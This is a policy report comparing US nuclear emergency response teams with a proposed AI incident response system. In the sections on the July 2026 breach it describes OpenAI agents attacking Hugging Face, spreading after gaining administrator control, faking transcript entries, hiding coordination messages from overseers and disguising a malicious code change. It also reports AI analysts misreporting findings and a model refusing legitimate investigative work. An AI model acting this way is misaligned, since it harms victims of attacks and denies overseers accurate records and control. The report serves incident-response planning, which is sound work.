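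### Pay and conflicts of interest

A government that wanted its own full-time AI responders would have to compete with AI companies for them. Egan and colleagues compare the best-paid post in the part of NIST's 2025 budget covering AI evaluation, at $164,000 a year, with a job on OpenAI's evaluation team advertised in November 2025 at $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different years and the jobs may not be equally senior. But even the bottom of OpenAI's range is about a fifth higher than the NIST salary, before equity. Evaluators are especially hard to hire because companies want the same skills for training new models, which pays better.

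An on-call system avoids part of this problem because the responder keeps an ordinary job and salary, and the government pays only for preparation and time on duty. National laboratories can also pay more than the civil service, though they would probably still struggle to match the shares that frontier developers offer.

If responders keep their jobs at AI companies, though, they bring their employers' interests with them. Employees of the company involved know its systems best, but they may be judging their own work, their manager's decisions or a product that affects the value of their shares. They should explain the systems and carry out a shutdown, and someone else should decide what went wrong and whether the repairs are good enough.

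A responder from a rival may learn valuable secrets, and the company under investigation has reason to distrust an unfavourable finding. It might then hand over as little as possible, which would slow the response even if the responder were fair. Rivals could more safely search their own records for a pattern supplied by the response team, or answer technical questions that did not identify the company. Someone who had recently left a developer could still own its shares, so might not be a good compromise.

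Weapons scientists are not entirely neutral either, since after an accident they may have to assess a weapon their own laboratory designed. But a mistake may embarrass the designers without losing their employer any customers.

Company responders would also need freedom to tell the government what they found. In a 2024 letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, anonymous OpenAI employees complained that the company's employment and exit agreements required staff to tell OpenAI when they communicated with government regulators. Egan and colleagues report that OpenAI released former employees from the agreements after public criticism. A responder bound by such a disclosure requirement could not give an agency confidential advice about their employer.

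Companies have their own reasons not to lend staff to the government. Egan and colleagues mention a frontier developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it against helping the government assess weapons risks, because the work might expose it to liability or regulation. Indemnity like DOE's could ease the concern about liability, but not the fear of regulation. The losses to be covered would probably differ from those of a nuclear accident. An AI responder might recommend shutting down a service that thousands of businesses use, or reveal a trade secret by mistake, and the government would have to decide in advance which of these losses it would cover.

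Security clearances are a smaller obstacle. The evidence in the July breach was commercially sensitive, and METR needed only an agreement with OpenAI to see it. Similar agreements could be enough for many AI incidents. Some responders would need a clearance when a foreign government might be behind an attack, or when a model had produced weapons information. They would have to get it before an emergency, since there would be no time to apply once one began.

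### What the laboratories could offer

The national laboratories do well on several of these points. They have thousands of cleared staff and no frontier model to sell, and their contracts require them to avoid conflicts of interest. A laboratory that took research money from a frontier developer would have to declare it and perhaps stand aside from that company's incidents. Egan and colleagues recommend that the government use federally funded research centres, which include DOE's laboratories, to reach technical talent, but say these centres should supplement the government's own experts rather than replace them.

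The laboratories also have classified computers. Responders could run a copy of a suspect model on an isolated machine and watch how it behaved, provided that the developer handed over the model and the software around it. This could be useful if the model contained weapons information too sensitive for an ordinary company network. Such an investigation would need much less computing capacity than training a rival to the largest models, which the government could not easily do because, according to Egan and colleagues, private companies own almost 94% of US computing capacity for AI.

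The laboratories know how to keep people ready for work they may rarely do. Volunteers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory are on call to go anywhere in the world after a contamination incident (PNNL, 2025). The laboratory also develops software for NEST and helps plan its exercises. A new AI roster could copy the duty lists, round-the-clock contact and credit in performance reviews with little change.

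DOE would have to create the day job that AI responders currently lack. A laboratory group could normally test new AI agents, try to break the controls around them and reconstruct failures from their logs. This work would give its members recent practice when an emergency came, as NEST's weapons scientists have. The group would need early access to models from several developers and enough interesting work to keep its staff from leaving for those companies. The laboratories' current AI testing would prepare staff mainly for cases that involve nuclear knowledge.

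## From the first call to a team at the scene

According to NNSA's undated fact sheet *Radiological Assistance Program (RAP)*, the program offers help at any hour to federal agencies, state, tribal and local governments, private businesses and individuals. The fact sheet lists a 24-hour telephone number for each of the eight regional offices of the time, and another number for DOE headquarters.

The *Region 8 Radiological Assistance Program Team Response Manual* (Webb, 1997) sets out what should happen after such a call in the region run from Richland, Washington. The manual is almost thirty years old, so some titles and forms will have changed, but later DOE documents fit the same basic sequence.

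### Taking the call

The RAP team leader, a DOE employee, records on a standard form where and when the incident happened, what radioactive material is involved, whether there is a fire, how many people are hurt or contaminated, and which emergency services have arrived. The leader then phones the caller back to confirm the request and asks whether the caller has told the appropriate authorities.

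If not, the leader tells the relevant state or federal agency and offers RAP's help. If that agency declines, only the paperwork remains. A private company can therefore start the process, but a public authority decides whether to accept a team.

The leader next considers whether a team needs to travel. Many requests need only telephone advice or a letter, according to Webb's *Radiological Assistance Program Plan Region 8* (1993). Under that plan, the local DOE official would probably not send anyone if other agencies could cope, but would consider sending a DOE team if it could get there sooner.

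The team must notify headquarters within 15 minutes of receiving a request for emergency help, but the manual does not require the leader to wait for permission. The Department of Energy's *Federal Radiological Monitoring and Assessment Center* (1992) describes a similar division of authority. Staff at a regional site assessed the requests they received and sent a RAP team first if the incident was clearly not major. Headquarters took over if that team found the incident too big to handle.

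Headquarters kept control of larger deployments. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Search Team* (1991) required headquarters' approval before the full bomb-search team could leave. A later NNSA fact sheet says headquarters directs all NEST activations after consulting other agencies. The difference makes sense because a bomb search may involve secret intelligence and an FBI investigation, whereas little is lost if a RAP team drives to a scrapyard and finds nothing dangerous.

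Today the headquarters contact point is the Watch Office, part of the Department of Energy's (DOE) emergency operations centre. Under DOE's 2026 order, managers of DOE sites must notify the NEST Director through this office when a radiological event could affect people beyond the site. The laboratories' contractors can meet their duty to notify NEST by contacting their RAP region. Organisations that hold DOE's nuclear material are also required to call, while outsiders may call if they want help.

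### Who goes

DOE uses four words for the stages of a response, which the Department of Energy defined in its 2022 order:

- Alert: members learn that they may be needed and stay available.
- Activate: members gather at their home stations but do not travel, for instance to analyse data remotely.
- Mobilise: people and equipment assemble, ready to leave.
- Deploy: they go to the scene.

The 2026 order uses the same terms without defining them. The NEST Director approves each stage, and must delegate command to another qualified person when unavailable. The Director must put any delegation of authority in writing, and can delegate to federal employees, military officers on loan to DOE and some temporary assignees, but not to ordinary laboratory staff.

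The Director can also activate the Nuclear Incident Team, a crisis staff that mobilizes NEST's people and equipment, arranges support for them, keeps senior officials informed and helps the Director control the operation. Under the 2022 order, officials activated it when they needed additional support, so a small RAP job could presumably go ahead without it.

A standard RAP team has eight members. The federal team leader represents DOE, the team captain manages the laboratory staff, and the team scientist analyses the data. The other five are health physics support staff, who search for radioactive sources, take measurements and collect samples. They carry detectors by hand, in backpacks or in vehicles, along with instruments that identify the material. If there may have been a release, they also bring air samplers and soil tools.

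The older fact sheet describes a team of seven, with a public information officer but no team scientist. The 2026 order lets NNSA send public affairs staff separately. In Webb's manual, one more person, the liaison director, stays at the operations centre to keep the team in touch with headquarters and find extra people or equipment.

Before leaving, the team holds a roll call and a safety briefing, with a checklist that includes hypothermia and reptiles. The leader calls the scene for an update and gives an arrival time.

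According to NNSA, as few as two people could deploy at first, provided that one was the DOE team leader. The team captain judges when the job needs more people and asks for them. Burke shows a response growing from one region's team to several, and then to specialised national teams with an advance party. A search team can also recruit local people, and NNSA claims that it can teach up to sixteen of them the basics of searching in less than an hour.

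### Who is in charge

On arrival, the team leader and captain report to the incident commander, the official who runs the response at the scene. The commander sets priorities, and RAP takes measurements and recommends what to do. If DOE is the lead federal agency, the RAP leader acts as its senior official until someone more senior arrives.

The scientists also have a chain of command within DOE. The 2026 order makes the NEST Director, or a delegate, responsible for responders' safety and security from the time they leave home or are activated until they return or the response ends. Under the 2022 order, the federal team leader at the scene had this responsibility. A Los Alamos physicist at an accident in another state remains a Los Alamos employee, but the Director accepts the risks of the operation, so Los Alamos doesn't have to approve each dangerous task from a distance.

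The Director may also depart from DOE directives and NEST procedures when an immediate decision is necessary to save life, protect critical infrastructure or property, or protect strategic national interests. The Director must then record the departure in writing within 24 hours and explain in as much detail as possible why it was justified. The power covers only DOE's own rules, so it gives the Director no authority over a city or a private company.

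In 2022 this power belonged to the senior DOE official at the scene, who had to send the written reasons to the head of NNSA's nuclear incident office. The 2026 order gives the power to the Director, who can delegate it, and does not name anyone to receive the record. The Director must keep a superior informed about all NEST operations, so that superior will probably hear of a serious departure, but the 2022 rule made it clearer who would check the decision.

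### How a response ends

RAP leaves when nobody needs its help or when state, local or commercial services can take over. It does not clean up, and whoever is responsible for the radioactive material remains responsible for the emergency.

Under Webb's manual, the team leader decides when to finish and tells the incident commander. The team packs up its samples and waste, checks the scene for equipment, and debriefs the commander. Members hand in their records within two working days of getting home, and the leader submits a final report within four.

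In 1991, the DOE team leader needed the agreement of the FBI's agent in charge and DOE headquarters to release NEST from a bomb search, though specialists could go home in stages as they finished their work. Under the 2026 order, the NEST Director declares when emergency conditions end.

### How fast the teams move

DOE's published response times measure different things. A team that is ready to leave in two hours may still have a long drive. Some times are counted from when a team is notified and others from when it is activated, and the latter leave out any time officials spend deciding whether to activate it. Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Federal Response Assets* (2017), a planning sheet for state officials, gives most of the times for consequence management, the work of measuring a radioactive release and advising on how to protect people.

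| Team | What the clock measures | Published time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | Notification to ready to leave | 2 hours in working hours, 4 hours otherwise | Burke; NNSA |
| RAP | Notification to arrival | Normally 4 to 6 hours | NNSA; Wisconsin Emergency Management |
| Search Response Team (seven people) | Notification to ready to leave | 4 hours | NNSA |
| Consequence management, first group | Activation to take-off | 4 hours | Wisconsin Emergency Management |
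| Consequence management, second group | Activation to departure | 12 hours | Wisconsin Emergency Management |
| Consequence management, third group | Activation to departure | 24 hours | Wisconsin Emergency Management |
| Full federal monitoring centre | Request to operation | 24 to 36 hours | Wisconsin Emergency Management |

The two RAP figures are compatible for nearby incidents. To arrive in the normal time, a team that leaves after two hours has two to four hours to travel. At night, a team that needs the full four hours to get ready has at most two hours to travel. The normal time can't apply everywhere, since the Richland region included Alaska.

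Unlike most of NEST, the Search Response Team consists of full-time emergency staff. Its target is still four hours, the same as for a RAP team of volunteers called out at night. Volunteers therefore need not be slower than full-time staff if their kit is packed and someone can always reach them.

Sending large numbers of people takes longer. According to the Nevada Site Office, the DOE office in charge of the Nevada test site, reinforcements from the laboratories and RAP regions begin to leave 24 hours after notification and can support round-the-clock work for several weeks. Wisconsin's sheet lists a "rapid response" for the Aerial Measuring System but gives no response time in hours.

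None of these times comes from DOE's orders. The 2026 order requires only that response times meet "interagency requirements", and the 2022 order uses the same phrase. The 1991 order on the search team set no response times either, but it required headquarters to test the team's readiness to deploy. The current order calls for a system to track NEST's performance, but DOE does not appear to publish how often its teams leave or arrive on time. The figures are best read as targets and typical times.

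### What took nine days in July 2026

Nine days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. Even a six-hour journey would have taken less than 3% of that time, so faster travel would have made almost no difference.

Notification was a much bigger problem. Hugging Face's disclosure was public for the last four of those days, and the two companies could have phoned each other, but nobody had compared Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's records.

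Once OpenAI's responders had an internal alert to follow, they made the connection in about a day. They knew from the alert which systems to examine, so an outside request to check for a specific account or log-in key might have taken longer.

Access caused a further delay. METR and Redwood's investigators began work at OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the two companies had matched their evidence. This was an inquiry, not an emergency response, so the gap doesn't show how fast they could have moved. A response team would still need to agree on the scope of its work and the rules for publication before an incident.

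RAP seldom has this problem because the people who ask for help usually control the scene. A fire chief at a lorry crash, for example, can let the team through the cordon. Hugging Face could have let a team into its own systems on the first day, but the evidence that identified the culprit was at OpenAI, where Hugging Face had no power to grant access.

Containment is the only task for which RAP would clearly have been too slow. OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test on 19 July, and the agents spread further in that time. An outside team on RAP's normal schedule would have arrived about when they began stopping it.

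### What an AI team could copy

A single number to call would be cheap to set up, and it would help a victim that doesn't know whose agent attacked it. RAP has several numbers, but every caller reaches the same system. The US agencies' October 2026 practices name three bodies to receive reports, which would work as well as a single number if all three immediately passed the reports to one desk.

The desk would need an intake form like RAP's. Staff could use it to ask whether the intruder is still active, which accounts and internet addresses it has used, whether anyone has saved the logs, and whom the caller has already told. The desk would also need a contact at each frontier developer who could answer at any hour and search the company's records.

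DOE's system also depends on its sites having a duty to call, and so far AI developers have no such duty. A hotline would not have helped Services Australia in the Medicare case unless OpenAI had used it. This part of the model would work for AI only if developers accept a duty to report, by agreement or by law.

Delegated authority to launch a team should transfer more easily. A duty officer could send two people to a developer without waiting for a minister or an agency head, if the developer had already agreed to admit them. The officer should be willing to send them for a near-miss. OpenAI's outage on 5 July, when agents had taken over an internal service, would have been a good reason to call. If the visit had proved unnecessary, two people would have lost a few days.

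These first visitors should include someone who understands agents' behaviour and someone who can preserve computer evidence, with a government employee in charge. A small group is quicker to assemble, and a company would probably rather show its secrets to two outsiders than to eight. Sending reinforcements may be harder than it is for RAP, which can add a second team because its members learn the same methods. An expert on one developer's systems may need time to learn another's.

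The NEST Director's power to waive rules would only partly carry over to AI incidents. The Director waives DOE's rules for people working under DOE's command. In an AI incident, the rules that slow a response would often be the developer's own, such as limits on who may see customers' data or log in to a research cluster, and a government official could not waive those. The developer could give one of its executives a similar power and require written reasons within 24 hours.

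That power should cover stopping agents, copying evidence and letting investigators in, but not restarting agents. NEST's rule is for cases where people could die if responders wait, while a delayed restart mainly costs the developer money. The written reasons should also go to a named person outside the team that made the decision, as they did under DOE's 2022 order.

The transfer of responsibility during a response is also worth copying. Physical danger would seldom be the main concern, but an AI tester's employer might worry about who would be responsible if the tester damaged a system or leaked a secret. If the government took charge of the tester's work from call-out to return, the employer would have less reason to refuse to send the tester. Indemnity would still have to be settled separately.

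### When someone has to be there

Most of an AI response could happen over a network, but agents that have taken administrator control may be able to block remote commands or falsify what the administrators see. Someone at the data centre may then have to disconnect machines by hand. The centre's own staff should do this, since they are already in the building. An outside specialist could advise them by telephone on what to disconnect first and warn them that cutting the power erases a machine's working memory, which may hold important evidence.

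Travel becomes more useful once the machines are isolated. An investigator cannot examine a disconnected computer remotely, so they have to visit it or wait for someone to copy its storage. Investigators also have to travel to examine material that a developer will not allow off its premises, such as a model's weights or unedited transcripts.

Classified information also requires a secure room. At a nuclear incident involving a weapon or classified parts, the NEST Director can set up a temporary secure facility inside an area officials have closed off. An AI team would more often use an existing secure room at a national laboratory or government office.

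According to the Department of Energy's history, one of RAP's regional teams is based at Livermore. That is roughly an hour's drive from the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it convenient for visits to the companies. Data centres are spread across the country and abroad, so a team might need to fly to one. In either case, two people could travel while their colleagues started on whatever records the company could send.

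## Remote analysis and the evidence it needs

An eight-person RAP team has one scientist to analyse its data. If the readings are puzzling, or the wind is carrying radioactive material towards a town, the scientist needs help from specialists in gamma-ray measurement, weather or radiation medicine. NEST's Home Team provides that help from the laboratories.

One part of it supports work on radioactive releases. Its members work at Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and the Remote Sensing Laboratory, according to *Emergency Response Assets*, a guide from NNSS, the former nuclear test site in Nevada. They put incoming measurements into a database, assess the hazard and send back maps. They also run a telephone line on which scientists, field teams and local officials can discuss the situation. State and local teams can ask for this help even if no federal team has set out.

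### How Triage identifies a radioactive source

Triage is the Home Team service for identifying radioactive material. Each radioactive substance gives off gamma rays at particular energies. Caesium-137, which is common in industrial gauges, emits them mainly at 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV). A detector counts the gamma rays at each energy, and the peaks in the resulting graph, called a spectrum, identify the substance.

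Hand-held instruments do this automatically, but they make mistakes. *U.S. Government Capabilities to Support Analysis of Gamma Ray Data* (Mercer, Blackadar and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of iridium-192, which engineers use to inspect welds. Its strongest peak is at 316.5 keV. The strongest peak of neptunium-237, which could be used in a bomb, is at 312.0 keV, so a low-resolution detector may be unable to distinguish the two.

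The U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiological TRIAGE* (2021), a set of training slides, traces the Triage service to a false alarm. In January 2002 someone found toy soldiers that contained a powder, and early results suggested it was highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs. Scientists at three laboratories reviewed the data and found only about 0.25% uranium-235, less than in natural uranium. The powder was depleted uranium and posed little threat.

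The slides also include a hypothetical case. A team searching a site before a public event finds a suspicious wooden box, about 50 cm on each side. A hand-held instrument identifies caesium-137. The team measures the box for ten minutes from 30 cm away, detects no neutrons, and notes 1.5 cm of plywood between the detector and the source. It then sends Triage the spectrum, photographs, and two comparison spectra, one of the local background and one of a known source.

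The analysts confirm caesium-137 and find no sign of bomb material. They also compare the whole spectrum with computer simulations, because shielding changes the spectrum's shape as well as its strength. The best match is a source of 5 curies (185 billion radioactive decays a second) behind 1 cm of lead. The team could see only plywood, so it learns about the lead from the analysts, who also warn that the source is strong enough to endanger people nearby.

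This works only if the team measures carefully. In *DOE Triage & Field Techniques* (2019), Marsh, an instructor at Idaho National Laboratory, asks for at least five minutes of counting for each of the three spectra, which adds up to 15 minutes before the analysts can start. He also shows how easily a team can report the wrong distance. In his example, a detector stands on the ground 2 feet from a large container. The hottest spot on the container is 6 feet higher up, and the source is probably 2.5 feet behind it. The true distance is:

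√(6² + (2 + 2.5)²) = 7.5 feet

Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance. An analyst told "2 feet" when the true distance was 7.5 feet would therefore underestimate the strength of the source by a factor of (7.5 ÷ 2)², or about 14.

NNSA's *Radiological Triage*, an archived official description, sets out the procedure. DOE's Watch Office takes the call, and an emergency response officer alerts the on-call scientist. RAP teams can also activate Triage themselves. Analysis begins within 10 minutes of the data arriving, and the field team gets results within 30 to 60 minutes. DOE's slides also list a final report within 24 hours.

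Scientists from at least two laboratories examine each case with different software, then discuss it by telephone. Mercer and colleagues counted 126 real cases by mid-2005, with customs officers the most frequent users. Most alarms came from harmless sources, such as industrial shipments or patients recently given radioactive treatment, so a quick answer often meant nobody had to send a team.

### Plumes, pooled measurements and a shared network

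The plume modellers at the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center (NARAC), in Livermore, also estimate how much radiation people could receive. Sites connected directly to the center's computer system can get a first map as soon as five minutes after reporting what happened, according to NNSS, while Minnesota's emergency management division tells its planners to expect one in five to ten minutes. Everyone else waits one to two hours. The connected sites presumably save most of that time because they set up the link and the working arrangements beforehand.

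NARAC can also trace measurements back to a source. In 2017, instruments across Europe and Asia detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, but no country admitted releasing it. NNSA says that NARAC used weather patterns and other data to implicate Russia, an analysis that required no Russian records.

After a large release, aircraft, state crews and federal teams may all take measurements. The Federal Radiological Monitoring and Assessment Center is the shared centre that combines and checks the measurements.

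NEST's staff also need to exchange documents, photographs and data with each other and with federal, state, local and non-governmental partners. PNNL built NEST.net, a cloud network with controlled access, for this purpose. In January 2025, PNNL described it as the first such network for these teams and was working on a classified version.

### Why analysts can trust a distant measurement

Field teams use their own detectors, so a smuggler who shields a source with lead still cannot edit the spectrum they record. Analysts still have to check that the detector is calibrated correctly, so they ask for a measurement of a known source.

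The signatures are also stable. Caesium-137 emits gamma rays at the same energies today as it did in 2002, regardless of who made it or how they plan to use it. The instruments change much more. By 2005, field teams were using more than fifty file formats, and new variations appeared every month, so Sandia wrote a program called Cambio to read them all and convert them into a few common ones.

Finally, analysts can check an odd spectrum against many measurements of real material. By 2005, a Los Alamos database held more than 2,000 examples, recorded with 15 instruments. Other agencies also sent data from unusual cases they had resolved. For investigations that need physical samples, laboratories in NNSA's National Nuclear Material Archive collect and keep nuclear specimens for comparison.

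### What an AI analyst would receive

Evidence from AI incidents is well suited to remote analysis because it is already digital. A victim can also collect some of it without outside help. In the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face's own logs were its equivalent of a detector reading. The company used them to establish the timeline and which credentials the intruder had touched, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

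The developer holds the rest of the evidence: the prompts, the agents' transcripts, the training records and the model's weights. If the developer never kept a transcript, a response team can't bring an instrument to recover it.

An agent may also be able to change the records. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says that most agents write to a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. In July, some of OpenAI's agents found a way to fake entries in the transcripts. METR describes one test in which an agent appeared to tell a computer to print the word "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden process had run a different command. METR could not rule out subtler fakes elsewhere.

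Even accurate logs may not show which agent acted. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for Artifactory, the internal software service that agents turned into a message board. A log that recorded only the credential would not identify the agent that had used it.

AI activity has no fixed signature like a caesium peak either. METR could pick out the July messages because agents consistently began them with "zz". It thinks they did this because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages at the top. In May, agents had left notes inside files, but in July they put messages in folder names. Someone searching for the May pattern would have missed the July board, and new models could change the method again.

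Responders can match a victim's evidence, such as a stolen log-in key, against a developer's records without relying on the agents' behaviour. This is the closest AI equivalent to identifying an isotope, but it doesn't show what the agents were trying to do.

The weights can help answer that question only if an investigator runs the model, because nobody can read an agent's motives directly from them. They are also the hardest evidence to share, since anyone with a copy could run the model for other purposes.

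### What the July investigators received

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research began with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the attack, such as mentions of Hugging Face's website. This search was a reasonable way to find the attackers, but it could miss agents that had helped plan or organise the attack.

METR pointed out the gaps, and in mid-August OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time OpenAI had searched for any agent that had interacted with the main message board during the breach. From the fuller set, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others. They had thought it was a stage of a project.

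The investigators also tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but many transcripts had gaps, so the records covered only a bit over 90% of it. An emergency team could run the same test on any developer's data.

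METR reported several other limits:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate these, and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July agents had administrator access to the computers that ran it, so they could have altered messages before the copy was made.
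- METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of Artifactory and erased the earlier messages from the live service.

The earlier messages may have survived in the storage that OpenAI saved on 5 July, but METR does not report seeing them. A saved copy helps outside investigators only if they know it exists and can access it.

METR praised OpenAI for being open and quick to answer questions, so these limits were not signs of obstruction. But the fullest set of transcripts reached the investigators 26 days after OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face. Triage promises an answer within an hour of receiving data, but an AI team may spend most of its time trying to get it.

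### What to prepare before an incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of an incident into three kinds: the system itself, such as its training data; its surroundings, such as hidden instructions in a web page; and the agent's reasoning, such as a misunderstanding of the user's request. The paper says investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools to tell these causes apart.

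An emergency team would need some of this within hours. The July breach suggests the following list, along with what a developer could prepare for each item:

| Needed within hours | What it would help establish | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with a time for every action | What the agents did, and in what order | A common format, and copies that agents cannot edit |
| Network and account logs | Which agents are still active and whom they have reached | A separate credential for each agent |
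| Prompts, settings and tool permissions | Whether anyone told the agents to do it | An automatic copy saved with every run |
| A frozen copy of the model and its software | Whether the behaviour happens again | A secure place to run it |
| Records of ordinary runs | What is unusual about this one | A reviewed library for each major model |
| Computing power and AI analysts | What is in records too long for people to read | Reserved capacity, and models tested for this work |

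Developers could use different logging software if a program converted their agent logs, as Cambio does with files from radiation detectors. But the program could not add information that a developer had never recorded. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* lists what agents should log, including messages, tool use, permission checks, changes to memory and network requests. It recommends storage that lets the system add entries but not rewrite old ones.

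Existing legal rules are less specific. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, discusses rules that require logs to be kept for at least six months but do not specify how to record tool use, memory changes or work passed between agents. Six months would have covered the roughly four months Google reportedly took to confirm its Gemini breach. But the paper warns that an attacker could compromise an agent so gradually that nobody notices until the early logs are gone.

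Keeping everything would be expensive, and the paper treats the volume of data as an unsolved problem. It would also put users' privacy at risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that logs may contain users' data, and that attackers can sometimes recover identities even after a company has removed the names. A sensible compromise would be to keep detailed records of internal tests, where agents have the fewest safeguards and customers are usually not involved, and to keep less from ordinary use unless an alert goes off.

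A library of normal behaviour should contain runs that people have reviewed, including known examples of cheating. METR estimates that less than 5% of the other entries in the part of Artifactory that held the July message board came from ordinary use. More than 90% seemed to come from agents cheating on cyber tasks. Anyone who had used those days as a baseline would have recorded cheating as normal. Developers would also have to update the library for each new model.

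Secure access is easier to arrange because outside testers already have rules for it. METR (2026) sorts the data it handles into four levels. The second-highest level covers the hidden reasoning of AI models and the output of unreleased ones, and the highest covers details of training and internal incidents. An emergency team would probably need data from both levels, so it should agree in advance who may see the data and where.

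A network like NEST.net could carry ordinary logs and messages between a victim, a developer and a response team. A developer could instead let approved analysts examine model weights and unedited transcripts in a locked-down workspace on its own computers. NARAC's connected sites get their maps quickly because the link already exists, and an AI team would likewise benefit from testing its connection to each developer before an emergency.

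### AI systems as analysts

Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models process. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, reading all 6.5 billion tokens once would have taken 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the second, and an investigation needs many readings.

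Hugging Face also used AI to examine the attack. It first tried commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus, according to Fortune. Their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an openly released Chinese model, and ran it on its own computers. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* quotes its advice to other companies to have such a model "vetted and ready before an incident". Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company.

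The Record reports that OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to OpenAI's models without the usual restrictions. METR's investigators had run into the same filters while working at OpenAI's offices, until the company lifted them. A response team should arrange access to models without these filters before an emergency.

An AI analyst that agrees to help may still do the job badly. METR's AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings.

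The AI analysts could also be too forgiving. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and that analyst suggested the concern might be overstated, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

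Both analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch either of them lying.

A later experiment gives some idea of how common these problems are. In *How good are slop-vestigators?*, researchers gave twelve AI models the logs from another OpenAI message board, which agents had set up on a German wiki. They scored each report mainly on how many of 38 findings from a human investigation it recovered. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, averaging 51.5%, although all of its two-hour runs switched to an older model partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 refused the task every time.

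OpenAI's models were much less likely than the others to suggest that the agents had come from inside an AI company. They still did poorly on this question when the researchers altered the logs to point to Anthropic, which is evidence against an attempt to protect OpenAI. The researchers found no statistically significant bias towards a model's own developer, and put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5%. An unintentional failure would still be a serious problem for a response team, because finding the source is one of its most urgent jobs.

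The experiment probably makes the work look easier than it is. The models received a fixed set of logs, whereas METR had to notice that its data were incomplete and ask for more.

Triage's rule of using two laboratories would strengthen the cross-checking that the October practices recommend. A response team could give the same evidence to models from two different companies, neither of them the developer under investigation, and run at least one of the models on its own computers. Models from different companies may make similar mistakes, so people should check the findings even when the models agree, starting with those that affect whether to shut a system down or whom to warn.

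## Training, qualification and exercises

Health physicists who join RAP already know how to measure radiation, but they may never have done it in a stadium car park at night while police officers wait for the result. NEST's training has to give them that experience and keep them in practice, because they may go months without a real call.

### Becoming and staying a responder

RAP members qualify through RAP Training for Emergency Response (RAPTER), a course DOE created in 1994 because the teams needed more technical training. In 2016, NNSA described the course as a mix of lectures, exercises in particular capabilities, and exercises in which a whole team responded to an incident. NNSA ran it four times a year, and existing members used the drills to renew their certification. In March 2016, teams from around the country met in Albuquerque and trained with the FBI, the New Mexico State Police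 and local agencies.

Members would not necessarily have to attend all four sessions each year. RAP had about 305 members in 2024. If each of them recertified at one session a year, each session would have to take about 76 people. A two-year cycle would halve that to 38.

Under the Department of Energy's 2026 order, each laboratory must make sure that its NEST members take part in an exercise, drill or training session as often as NEST's "campaign planning" requires. The order sets no fixed interval. NEST's leaders can therefore change the frequency without rewriting the order, but a state governor could not tell from it whether a responder last trained six months or three years ago.

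The National Guard is more specific about its Civil Support Teams, which identify chemical, biological and radiological hazards for local authorities. Each team must show every 18 months that it can perform 11 tasks as a group, according to EIN Presswire's *Specialized NY Team Masters Evaluation Challenge*. In one evaluation, a New York team of 21 did not know when the call would come or where it would have to go. The team had to find a radiation source in a park. Then one of the two searchers pretended to have hit his head, and his colleagues had to drag him out and decontaminate him.

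NEST members train, sometimes in rough conditions, to work in cities, in the countryside and at sea. DOE accepts that some of this training will expose them to hazards like those of a real response. Organisers must keep the hazards as low as practical and describe them early enough for members' managers to assess the risk. Where possible, the NEST Director should attend the more dangerous events.

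### A common task list

The order also requires a "Universal Task List", a standard set of jobs that responders must be able to do. The list covers the Field Element, the Home Team and the training of partner agencies. NNSA has to test members' proficiency and check that the tests are valid. A new Federal Curriculum Council sets common standards for all NEST training.

A shared list of qualification requirements matters because the regions send teams to reinforce each other. If a team from Idaho joins one from Livermore, its captain needs to know that "qualified" means the same thing in both places. After each exercise or emergency, the laboratories must help identify the lessons, and the office that runs NEST tracks whether anyone has acted on them.

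DOE sites with radioactive material must invite at least one NEST team to an exercise every three years, with at least six months' notice. The order does not require NEST to accept.

Partner agencies get their own training. CTOS, a training centre at the Nevada site, offers free courses to eligible US citizens, who can return for a refresher every three years. It also teaches elsewhere. NDPC's *CTOS and TEEX training enhances national urban search and rescue radiological response* (2026) describes a course on the first stage of a radiological or nuclear incident, given to two Texas search-and-rescue teams. The instructors use real radioactive material in a controlled setting, so students see how their detectors would react at a real scene.

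### From one-day workshops to national exercises

Emergency planners use several kinds of exercise. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scenario. In a command post exercise, managers make decisions and pass messages as they would in an emergency, while controllers invent most of what happens in the field. In a full-scale exercise, field teams also deploy.

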